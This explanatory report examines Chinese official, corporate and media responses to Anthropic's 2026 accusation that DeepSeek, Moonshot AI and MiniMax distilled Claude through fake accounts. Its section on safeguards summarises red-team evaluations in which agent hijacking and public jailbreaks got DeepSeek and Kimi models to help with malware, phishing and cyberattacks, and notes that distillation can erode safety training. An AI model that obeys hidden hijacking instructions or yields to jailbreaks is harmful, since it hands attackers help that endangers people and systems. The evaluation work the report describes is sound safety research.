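# How Chinese officials, companies and media answered Anthropic's distillation accusations of February 2026

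## What Anthropic alleged and why it called for a reply

On 23 February 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Chinese officials and media responded over the following weeks, but not all to the same charge, partly because Anthropic had made several in one post.

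DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose parent is the investment firm High-Flyer, shook markets in early 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones, according to The News. Yang Zhilin and three fellow Tsinghua University alumni founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023, The Wire China (2025) reported, and its models are called Kimi. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 9 January 2026 and told investors that over 70 per cent of its revenue came from overseas, according to TechNode (2026).

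### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. For example, a company that wants its model to get better at repairing faulty computer code could pay programmers to write thousands of worked examples. It could instead send thousands of faulty programs to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers, which is quicker and far cheaper.

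Besides providing answers, a teacher model can score the student model's attempts or write the tasks. Both the scores and the tasks are used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traced the technique to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that Google still distils its large Gemini models into the smaller, faster Gemini Flash. Academics distil commercial models too, and the industry mostly regards this as legitimate so long as they are not building a commercial rival. The student model learns only from samples of the teacher's output, while the teacher's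 parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on its developer's machines.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post that started the dispute, describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method". The company objected to competitors doing it at scale and without permission, which it called a "distillation attack". A more neutral term is "distillation campaign", meaning the large-scale, unauthorised collection of a model's outputs for training.

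### The figures

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it says users opened under false pretences to access Claude in breach of its terms and regional limits. The number of exchanges varied widely among the three companies.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, nearly four in every five. According to Anthropic, MiniMax targeted Claude's ability to write software over many steps with little human help, and to use and coordinate other programs as tools. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

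Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, about a fifth of the total. It sought a wider range of capabilities: coding and data analysis, tool use, computer vision, and agents that can operate a computer by themselves. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers.

The figure for DeepSeek was over 150,000, less than one per cent of the total. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning on many kinds of task, and had used it to grade answers against a rubric for reinforcement learning. It said DeepSeek had also asked for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic guessed that DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

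DeepSeek nevertheless comes first in Anthropic's list and in the Bloomberg Law headline *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). A reader who knew only DeepSeek's name could easily assume that it accounted for most of the 16 million exchanges, though most were MiniMax's.

These counts are hard to turn into a measure of harm. Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were, so outsiders cannot work out how much training text the companies obtained. The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the activity lasted anywhere from weeks to months, and a busy programmer might have as many exchanges in that time. Klein called the gains to the Chinese models "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not say precisely how large they were. Two months later, Toner thought that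 distillation had probably helped Chinese developers to some degree but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept so close behind American ones.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to an organisation "with high confidence", using IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection), request metadata (information that accompanies a request, other than its text) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their services.

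Anthropic said it used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the activity against the company's public product plans. As evidence that the accounts were collecting training data rather than doing ordinary work, it cited heavy use focused on a few narrow skills, with near-identical requests arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

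This is a reasonable way to build such a case, but readers of the post cannot check it. Anthropic closed by saying that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but the post contains only a description of the evidence and a statement of confidence, with no logs, account records or names of individuals. The company said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

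The accusations gained some support on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory makes it less likely that Anthropic simply misidentified the companies, but it may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic had told Fox News in February that it had already given its findings to the US government.

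### The events around the post

Anthropic's accusation fell in the middle of several other disputes, and Chinese commentators drew on most of them.

- 4 September 2025: Anthropic tightened its ban on Chinese customers. Under the new rule, set out in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company may not use Claude if businesses from China or another unsupported region own more than half of it, directly or indirectly, wherever it operates.
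- 12 February 2026: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google published a warning about distillation of its Gemini models the same day.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic published its post. On the same day a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China.
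- 27 February 2026: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, TechSpot reported, after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude.

The rules that Anthropic accused the three companies of breaking included its September 2025 ban. Anthropic justified the ban on security grounds, arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their leaders prefer. It was also already concerned that Chinese-controlled firms might distill Claude to advance their own AI and compete with American companies.

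### Three claims in one post

Anthropic's narrowest claim was contractual: the campaigns violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions. It does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic did not say that the companies had broken a particular law. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that the three were accused of having "violated corporate law", but that phrase is not in Anthropic's post, and Lichtenberg also noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit. Toner likewise described the conduct as a contractual violation, and left open whether rebuilding a competitor's training data in this way might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

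The post also made a much broader claim about national security. American developers build safeguards into their models to stop people from using them for purposes such as making biological weapons or mounting cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that an illicitly distilled model is unlikely to keep those safeguards, and that foreign developers could then pass its abilities on to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. If the developer also releases the model for anyone to download, no government can withdraw it. OpenAI had made a similar argument about safeguards in its memo eleven days earlier. The argument has some merit, since a model trained on another model's coding answers will not necessarily learn to refuse the same requests. But it is a prediction, and Anthropic reported no test of any model from the three companies and gave no instance of a Chinese agency using one.

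Anthropic also cited the campaigns as a reason to keep US export controls on advanced AI chips to China, which it has long supported. Critics point to the rapid progress of companies like DeepSeek as proof that the controls do not work. Anthropic replied that this progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and so is much weaker evidence of Chinese ingenuity under restriction than the critics suppose. It added that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, so limiting their supply would slow both ordinary training and distillation.

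This is the weakest of the three as the post presents it. "In significant part" is a claim about how much distillation contributed, which Anthropic could not measure. The post also gives no estimate of how many chips a company needs to learn from 150,000 exchanges, or from 13 million. Its claims that distillation undermines the controls and that it strengthens the case for them are in some tension. They are compatible if chips are the bottleneck for distillation, but Anthropic would need to show that. Klein's comments to Fox News gave chips slightly less weight. Klein said that they still "very much matter", but that reinforcement learning is increasingly critical to staying ahead and distillation lets a rival extract its results.

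The argument was also useful in a policy fight that was still open in Washington that month. Trump had decided in December 2025 to let Chinese firms buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but shipments were still stalled over the conditions, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Anthropic was taking the side that Beijing opposed.

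Each of the three claims calls for an answer from a different party. Only the companies can say whether their staff held the accounts and what they did with Claude's responses. An embassy is badly placed to discuss Claude's terms of service, but it can object to export controls and to warnings about security threats without saying whether the copying took place.

### The Chinese government's part

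Anthropic accused the three labs, not the Chinese government, of running the campaigns. The company told Fox News that it had no evidence that the government had directly coordinated them. That wording leaves open whether the government knew about the campaigns or encouraged them, and Anthropic's post refers to foreign labs "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party" without making clear whether these three are among them.

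Others in Washington were less careful. On the day of OpenAI's memo, the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, called distillation "part of the [Chinese Communist Party's] playbook: steal, copy, and kill". In April, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, described an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to the same committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood cited Anthropic's figures, but they provide no evidence either way about state involvement.

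In their September 2026 advisory, the agencies judged that the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, a weaker claim than that they had acted on its orders. This went further than Anthropic had, but not as far as Moolenaar or Mahmood. No US agency had publicly said even that much in February. Klein told Fox News that naming the companies might prompt "thoughtful government action", or at least some engagement from the companies.

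## The embassy's statement and the charge of overstretched national security

The best-known Chinese statement of that week was about chips. The embassy in Washington gave it to Reuters for its 23 February report on DeepSeek's alleged use of banned Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. The senior US official who made the claim thought the chips were probably at a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal their use. The official would not say how the US government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

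The embassy said Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines" and "overstretching the concept of national security". It also objected to "expansive use of export controls" and to "politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues".

Distillation comes up only near the end of the report, where the official adds that the new model probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters did not print its question to the embassy, so the question may have covered distillation too. But Reuters placed the embassy's words among the other replies about the chips, and the clause on export controls fits that subject. Quoting the sentence as Beijing's answer to Anthropic merges two stories that broke on the same day. Searches found no separate embassy comment from February or March on Anthropic's post.

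### The foreign ministry's answer

At the Chinese foreign ministry's regular press conference the next day, 24 February 2026, AFP asked whether the ministry wished to comment on Anthropic's accusation. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said "I'm not familiar with that" and took the next question. Reuters had already asked about the Blackwell chips in the same session. Mao said she was not familiar with that story either, but added that China had made its "principled position" on American chip exports clear more than once.

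The phrase is a way of declining a question, so it is little evidence of what the ministry knew. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, used the same words at the ministry's press conference on 26 March 2026 about a report that Chinese authorities had barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country.

It is odder that Mao stopped there. AFP had asked a similar question at the ministry's press conference on 5 September 2025, the day after Anthropic tightened its ban on Chinese-controlled customers. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he was "not familiar with the specifics", but added that China opposes politicizing trade and technology and using them "as a weapon and a tool". Mao could have repeated that sentence in February. Two guesses are that the ministry had not yet agreed on a line, since Anthropic's post was less than a day old and the nine-day Spring Festival holiday had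 only just ended, and that it wanted to avoid a quarrel while the two governments were discussing a visit by President Trump to China.

The transcripts of the ministry's remaining press conferences that week, on 25, 26 and 27 February, contain no question or answer about Anthropic or distillation. On the 27th a Chinese reporter asked about China's AI patents and its commitment to protecting intellectual property, and Mao replied by praising the robots at the Spring Festival Gala. At the briefing of 26 March, the Chinese news outlet The Paper cited MiniMax's "widely acclaimed" model as a highlight of the year. Lin credited Chinese AI to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology", and neither mentioned Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax.

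The ministry commented much more readily once the US government took up the accusation. In April it called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Mao Ning also rejected them in September, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

### What each clause objects to

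"Drawing ideological lines" is a complaint about sorting countries and companies by political system. It could apply to Anthropic's post, which warns of "authoritarian governments" and the Chinese Communist Party. But a government can also single out a country because of what its army might do with a technology, and the embassy did not discuss that.

"Overstretching the concept of national security" means treating an ordinary question of trade or technology as a security threat. The wording implies that the embassy accepted some technologies as security matters, but the embassy did not say where the limit lies or why the most advanced AI chips fall outside it.

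The objection to "expansive use of export controls" is likewise about breadth, so it is consistent with China's imposing controls of its own. The embassy did not say whether DeepSeek had the Blackwells, and its objection is not evidence either way, because a company can obey or break a rule it considers too broad.

In Chinese official usage, "politicizing" means turning a commercial or technical matter into a tool of state rivalry. Of the four clauses, this one would fit Anthropic's post best, because Anthropic used a dispute over accounts and terms of service to make an argument about chip exports.

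All four clauses concern the behaviour of other governments, not DeepSeek's. The embassy neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had used banned chips, and it did not mention distillation. No later disclosure about chips or fraudulent accounts could therefore prove the statement false. That is convenient for diplomats who may not know the facts, but it also means the statement is not evidence for or against any of Anthropic's allegations.

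### An old formula

Three of the four clauses in the embassy's statement had appeared, in the same order, in a foreign ministry answer a year earlier. At the ministry's press conference on 10 February 2025, a reporter from the state newspaper China Daily asked about the success of DeepSeek's latest model. Guo Jiakun replied that China was against "drawing lines along ideological difference", overstretching the concept of national security, and politicizing trade and technology issues. The question was friendly and contained no accusation against DeepSeek.

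The clause on export controls came from the long dispute over chips. When the Biden administration issued new rules on AI exports, Guo told a press conference on 14 January 2025 that the United States was overstretching national security and "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China". China's commerce ministry had used similar words two months earlier, when asked about a plan to put as many as 200 Chinese chip companies on a trade restriction list (MOFCOM, 2024). The embassy's wording in 2026 was milder. It used "expansive use" instead of "abusing" and did not name the United States as the offender.

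The charge of overstretching national security is older still, and Chinese officials have not limited it to chips. In early 2023 the White House gave federal agencies 30 days to delete the video app TikTok from their devices. At the press conference of 28 February 2023, Mao Ning said that the United States was "over-stretching the concept of national security", and asked how unsure of itself a superpower must be to fear "a young people's favorite app". Xinhua's *Spokesperson* (2025) reported that Chinese officials made the same charge against South Korea in February 2025, after some of its government departments blocked access to DeepSeek.

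These measures differ widely in scope. A ban on one app on government phones is very narrow, while the January 2025 rules sorted the world's countries into tiers of access to AI chips. Chinese officials described both as overstretching, so their use of the phrase does little to show whether a measure goes too far, though they could still be right in a particular case.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

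The embassy was not replying to Anthropic's post, but the post is a fair case for testing the charge, because Anthropic did present a breach of its terms as a threat to national security. It argued that distilled models lack safeguards, that their abilities can reach armies and surveillance agencies, and that distillation undermines export controls.

Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse some requests and by running separate filters on their service that check what goes in and out. A company that collects Claude's answers about coding gets neither safeguard, since the filters stay on Anthropic's servers and the answers contain few refusals to imitate. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the fullest statement of the security case, adds that academic and industry research suggests distillation can erode a model's safety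 training.

But the developer of the student model can train it to refuse requests too. In its own post, Anthropic guessed that DeepSeek wanted "censorship-safe" questions so it could train its models to steer away from topics such as dissidents. A company that can do that can presumably also train a model to steer away from pathogens. If it doesn't, the reason is its priorities rather than the origin of its training data.

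US government tests of Chinese models provide a partial record of what the companies have actually done. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found DeepSeek's "far more susceptible" to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models then gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

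CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights rather than using the company's own service, so any filters on that service did not affect the results. That is a reasonable way to test a model that anyone can download. The American models in the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which suggests that the gap is not simply between open and closed models.

Newer DeepSeek models do not seem to be better protected. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time, on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

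The newest government test of a Moonshot model is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation done in July 2026, between the model's launch on 16 July and the planned release of its weights. When testing its safeguards, the two institutes found that Kimi K3 assisted offensive cyber operations "without pushback" (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*). The model also completed a simulated attack on a network.

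The comparison with American models is less straightforward here. TechInformed noted that the institutes had switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, and had given Kimi K3 only some of the tests because of how it was hosted. Kimi K3's abilities were also uneven. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20.

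Chinese testers have also found weaknesses in Chinese models' safeguards. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the work of CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. CAICT rated two models high-risk in its assessments of coding models. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk".

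But weak safeguards are not evidence of distillation. A developer that wrote every training example itself and spent little on safety would get the same test results. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to compare the same model trained with and without Claude's answers, and Anthropic reported no such experiment. The DeepSeek results are especially hard to connect to Anthropic's accusation because CAISI tested those models in 2025, and Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek had used Claude or which model it was training.

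GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, complicates the matter further because its results were somewhat better. CAISI tested the model and found its safeguards mixed. It would help to develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The US agencies' September advisory accuses Z.ai of distillation too, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, so GLM-5.2 cannot safely be treated as an undistilled model for comparison. If that accusation is true, companies that distill can still differ in how well they protect their models, which again suggests that the developer's choices matter.

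Anthropic is right that some of these companies release capable models with poor safeguards, and that is a security concern. Distillation adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes those models more capable. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain in capability is "difficult to measure from the outside".

### Whether the abilities reach armies and surveillance agencies

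Anthropic named no Chinese military or surveillance system that uses abilities extracted from Claude. Just Security supplies some of the missing evidence. It cites the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, which documented dozens of procurement contracts by China's People's Liberation Army for systems built on DeepSeek models. It also cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related military contracts by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, which found that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, gives the work of commercial AI companies a regular route into the armed forces. US officials have gone further and said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations.

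This is good evidence that the Chinese military buys systems built on DeepSeek's models, but much weaker evidence about distillation. DeepSeek accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, and Just Security cites no such contracts for MiniMax, which accounted for most of them. The evidence also does not show that any ability in those systems came from an American model. The Chinese military could also download an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, without fraudulent accounts or a Chinese developer. American forces use commercial AI too, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

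Still, the matter is more than an ordinary trade question. If a company supplies an army, that army's rivals have reason to care how good the company's products are, wherever the improvements came from. Chinese officials reason in the same way. In the foreign ministry's *Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks Against China*, published on 3 March 2026, Mao Ning responded to reports that the US Department of War was talking to leading AI companies about using their tools to scout China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses. Mao called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace". The reported talks were about possible partnerships, and the ministry treated them as a security matter without waiting for proof that any company's model had been used in an attack.

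The embassy's charge that national security is being overstretched is weakest on military use, which is a core national security concern. Critics can still fairly fault Anthropic for offering no evidence about the three companies' military customers.

### Whether distillation weakens export controls

The charge is stronger against Anthropic's argument about export controls. The United States restricts chips to preserve its lead in computing power. Just Security, citing an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. A Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers benefits from some of that American computing without importing any chips. Just Security writes that distillation undercuts the purpose of the controls "at the software layer".

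This is plausible as a description, but it makes distillation a security threat only if the American lead in AI is a matter of national security and not just a commercial advantage. Without some limit on that premise, almost anything that helps a Chinese company catch up becomes a threat, including a published American research paper or a talented engineer who moves back to Beijing. This is a clear example of what Chinese officials mean by overstretching national security.

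Some American writing on trade law supports them. Kho and McNamara, in *Focus on China*, discuss the "expansive use of national security measures" to address worries about economic competitiveness, which is very close to the embassy's wording. CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out in *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 confines such controls to "genuine national security concerns", such as items with military uses, and to specific foreign policy aims such as protecting human rights. It adds that the United States had never previously treated export controls as bargaining chips.

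Recent US decisions have made the export controls look more like bargaining tools. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing sales of H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming they would be denied. As part of a trade truce with China, it also suspended until November 2026 a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on the restricted list. The White House adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported selling advanced chips to China, arguing that this discourages competitors like Huawei from catching up. Sacks was therefore making an argument about industrial competition from within a government that justifies its controls on national security grounds.

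Chinese scholars have drawn a similar conclusion about distillation. Fudan University's centre on AI governance analysed a White House memo on the subject by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and concluded that Washington wanted to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, "aligned with America's own interests" (Fudan University, 2026). The centre went further than the embassy by giving its view of what the American policy is for.

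Supporters of the controls reply that the commercial and military parts of the lead cannot be separated, because computing power that trains a programming assistant can also train a system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks. The Asia Society notes that advocates of tighter controls consider them prudent "even at clear and mounting economic costs", because advanced computing could shape future military balances. Saif Khan, a former White House security official, told Reuters that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips. If so, the controls restrict Chinese developers even though some chips get through.

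That is a respectable case for restricting chips, but it gives less support to Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation. The official who spoke to Reuters attributed DeepSeek's new model first to banned chips and second to distillation. Both may be true, but the more of DeepSeek's progress is due to the chips, the less can be due to Claude's answers.

The remedies proposed on security grounds also bear on whether the security argument is overstretched. Anthropic's countermeasures were better detection, stricter checks on educational, research and startup accounts, and changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training, all of which a company could justify as protection against fraud. Just Security proposes that the government first cut the three companies off from American exports, then bar American cloud providers from supplying them with computing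 power for training and, if they still did not stop, freeze them out of the American financial system. It justifies these steps mainly by the need to keep American AI abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, so they depend heavily on the link to those systems, for which it has the least direct evidence.

### China's own broad concept of security

The Chinese government, whose officials accuse others of overstretching national security, itself defines the term very broadly. Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" view of national security in 2014 that covers the economy, technology and culture as well as military defence, and China has since passed a series of laws to put it into practice, including the Export Control Law of 2020. Dechun Zhang and Ruoxin Su, writing for the Dutch research network China Kennisnetwerk (2026), argue that the law marked a shift from following international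 non-proliferation practice towards using trade as an instrument of state power.

China cited national security for its own export controls at the same briefing where Mao Ning said she was not familiar with Anthropic's accusation. The commerce ministry had announced that day that it was putting 20 Japanese entities on an export control list and another 20 on a watch list. Asked why, Mao said China was acting "to safeguard national security and interests" and to stop Japan from remilitarizing, and called the measures "completely legitimate, justified and lawful".

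This shows that Beijing does not hold itself to a narrow concept of security, but it does not answer the charge, because Chinese lists of Japanese companies have no bearing on whether Anthropic or the US government has exaggerated a threat. Chinese officials can also say that the United States started it. China Kennisnetwerk partly supports this. It describes China's export controls as a response to what Beijing perceived as American weaponisation of trade, but adds that they are mainly meant to deter and coerce, and that they also serve industrial policy.

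The breadth of China's national security doctrine matters more for Anthropic's argument about military use. China counts technology as part of national security and has a policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces, which gives foreigners a reason to expect that the state will have access to what DeepSeek or MiniMax learns. It is hard for Chinese officials to present AI abroad as an ordinary trade issue when their own laws and policies treat it as a matter of national security.

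## What DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax said, and what their silence shows

The three companies were better placed than any official to say whether their staff had trained models on Claude's answers, but in February none of them said either way. Fox News, which obtained Anthropic's account before other outlets, asked all three for comment and had received no replies when it published. CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* (2026) reports that it could not immediately reach them. On 24 February, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from any of the three. TechInformed, publishing that day or later, found that they had not responded publicly or to media requests.

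The lack of a reply on the first day means little, because Anthropic published on a Monday in America, when it was already early Tuesday in China. No reply from March is known either, though an employee's remark on the Chinese social media sites Weibo or Zhihu would be easy to miss.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek often leaves press questions unanswered, including Reuters' questions about the Blackwell chips. In September, it did not reply when Bloomberg asked outside office hours about new allegations from Anthropic, according to a Taiwanese article by 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

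In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the February figure, and said that DeepSeek had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude. DeepSeek also ignored questions about chips, so its failure to answer questions about Claude is weak evidence of anything.

Its fullest known statement on distillation came five months before Anthropic's post and concerned OpenAI. In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that had made the company famous. Press reports in January 2025 had suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. During peer review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to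 Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They acknowledged that the base model they built R1 from had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text.

The denial covers only one model, one supplier and one kind of training material. It does not cover DeepSeek's later models, Claude, or the use of another company's model to grade answers, which Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of.

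It is still worth more than a press statement, because the referees could ask follow-up questions and *Nature* published the exchange. One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", but thought it too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside its models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

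But DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so readers of the paper have to rely on the company's account of where the reasoning examples came from. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on a Springer Nature site, listed training data contamination among its objections and called for structured data documentation and independent audits. Extending such an audit to DeepSeek's later models would also help settle whether they were trained on Claude's outputs.

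### Moonshot AI

In the week of Anthropic's post, Moonshot gave Chinese reporters details of its fundraising but issued no formal reply to the accusation. It spoke about distillation in July, after launching Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that some people online were calling distilled.

On the morning of 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, rejected this in an interview. He said that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of existing ones, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a report by China's National Business Daily.

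Huang described three techniques. The first is an optimizer, which adjusts a model's parameters during training. Huang claimed that it lets Moonshot get as much from 20 trillion tokens, or word fragments, as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. The second is a new form of attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text, designed to work better on very long tasks. The third changes how information passes between the model's layers, and Huang said it makes K3 25 per cent more efficient to run.

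These are plausible reasons for K3's performance. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, criticized the model because free downloads reduce the rewards for developing frontier AI, but he conceded that distillation could not explain how good it was.

However, Huang described how Moonshot built K3, while Anthropic's accusation concerned what Moonshot trained on. Both can be true, since a better optimizer would also get more out of Claude's answers. Huang also said that the world had nearly run out of usable training data, which gives any developer a reason to want another model's outputs. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by 27 July and says that it publishes its core technology, so outsiders can examine much of what Huang described, but they can't examine the training data in the same way.

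Huang therefore denied that K3 was a copy. As reported, Huang did not say that Moonshot had never trained on Claude's outputs or discuss the fraudulent accounts. Huang spoke the day before Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, so the denial was not a reply to Kratsios. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* obscures this sequence by saying that Moonshot "has denied the charge" and then giving the explanation about architecture. Park (2026) reported at the time, in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, that the company had not responded to Kratsios.

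One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did respond, in a personal post on X on 23 July. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, which he called "Guinness World Record stuff". The post appears in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Xian's arithmetic is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Fable's outputs helped, because a developer can give a nearly finished model extra training in a few days. It does not apply to older Claude models, which had been available for longer.

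Anthropic's own September report attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and says the campaigns Anthropic detected targeted its older Opus models. It describes only Z.ai as targeting Fable. So Xian may have been right about Fable even if Moonshot was distilling Claude on a large scale.

The same report accuses Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, most of them to Opus, and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the report, 林 writes. This is slightly more informative than no reply, because it shows that the company received the question and chose not to deny the claim.

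### MiniMax

MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, but it has said the least. It was also the only one of the three listed on a stock exchange at the time, and its shareholders might have wanted an explanation. No MiniMax filing to the Hong Kong exchange about the accusation has come to light. That is not very surprising, since Anthropic's post was already public and MiniMax had no obvious duty to report it.

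MiniMax's share price doesn't show what investors believed about the accusations. Its shares were up 5.5 per cent by 11.05 a.m. on 24 February, according to Lv and Zhang in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, but they had fallen more than 13 per cent the day before. Shares in Z.ai, which Anthropic had not accused at that point, rose 15.9 per cent the same morning after an even steeper fall. Both companies were probably just recovering from a sell-off.

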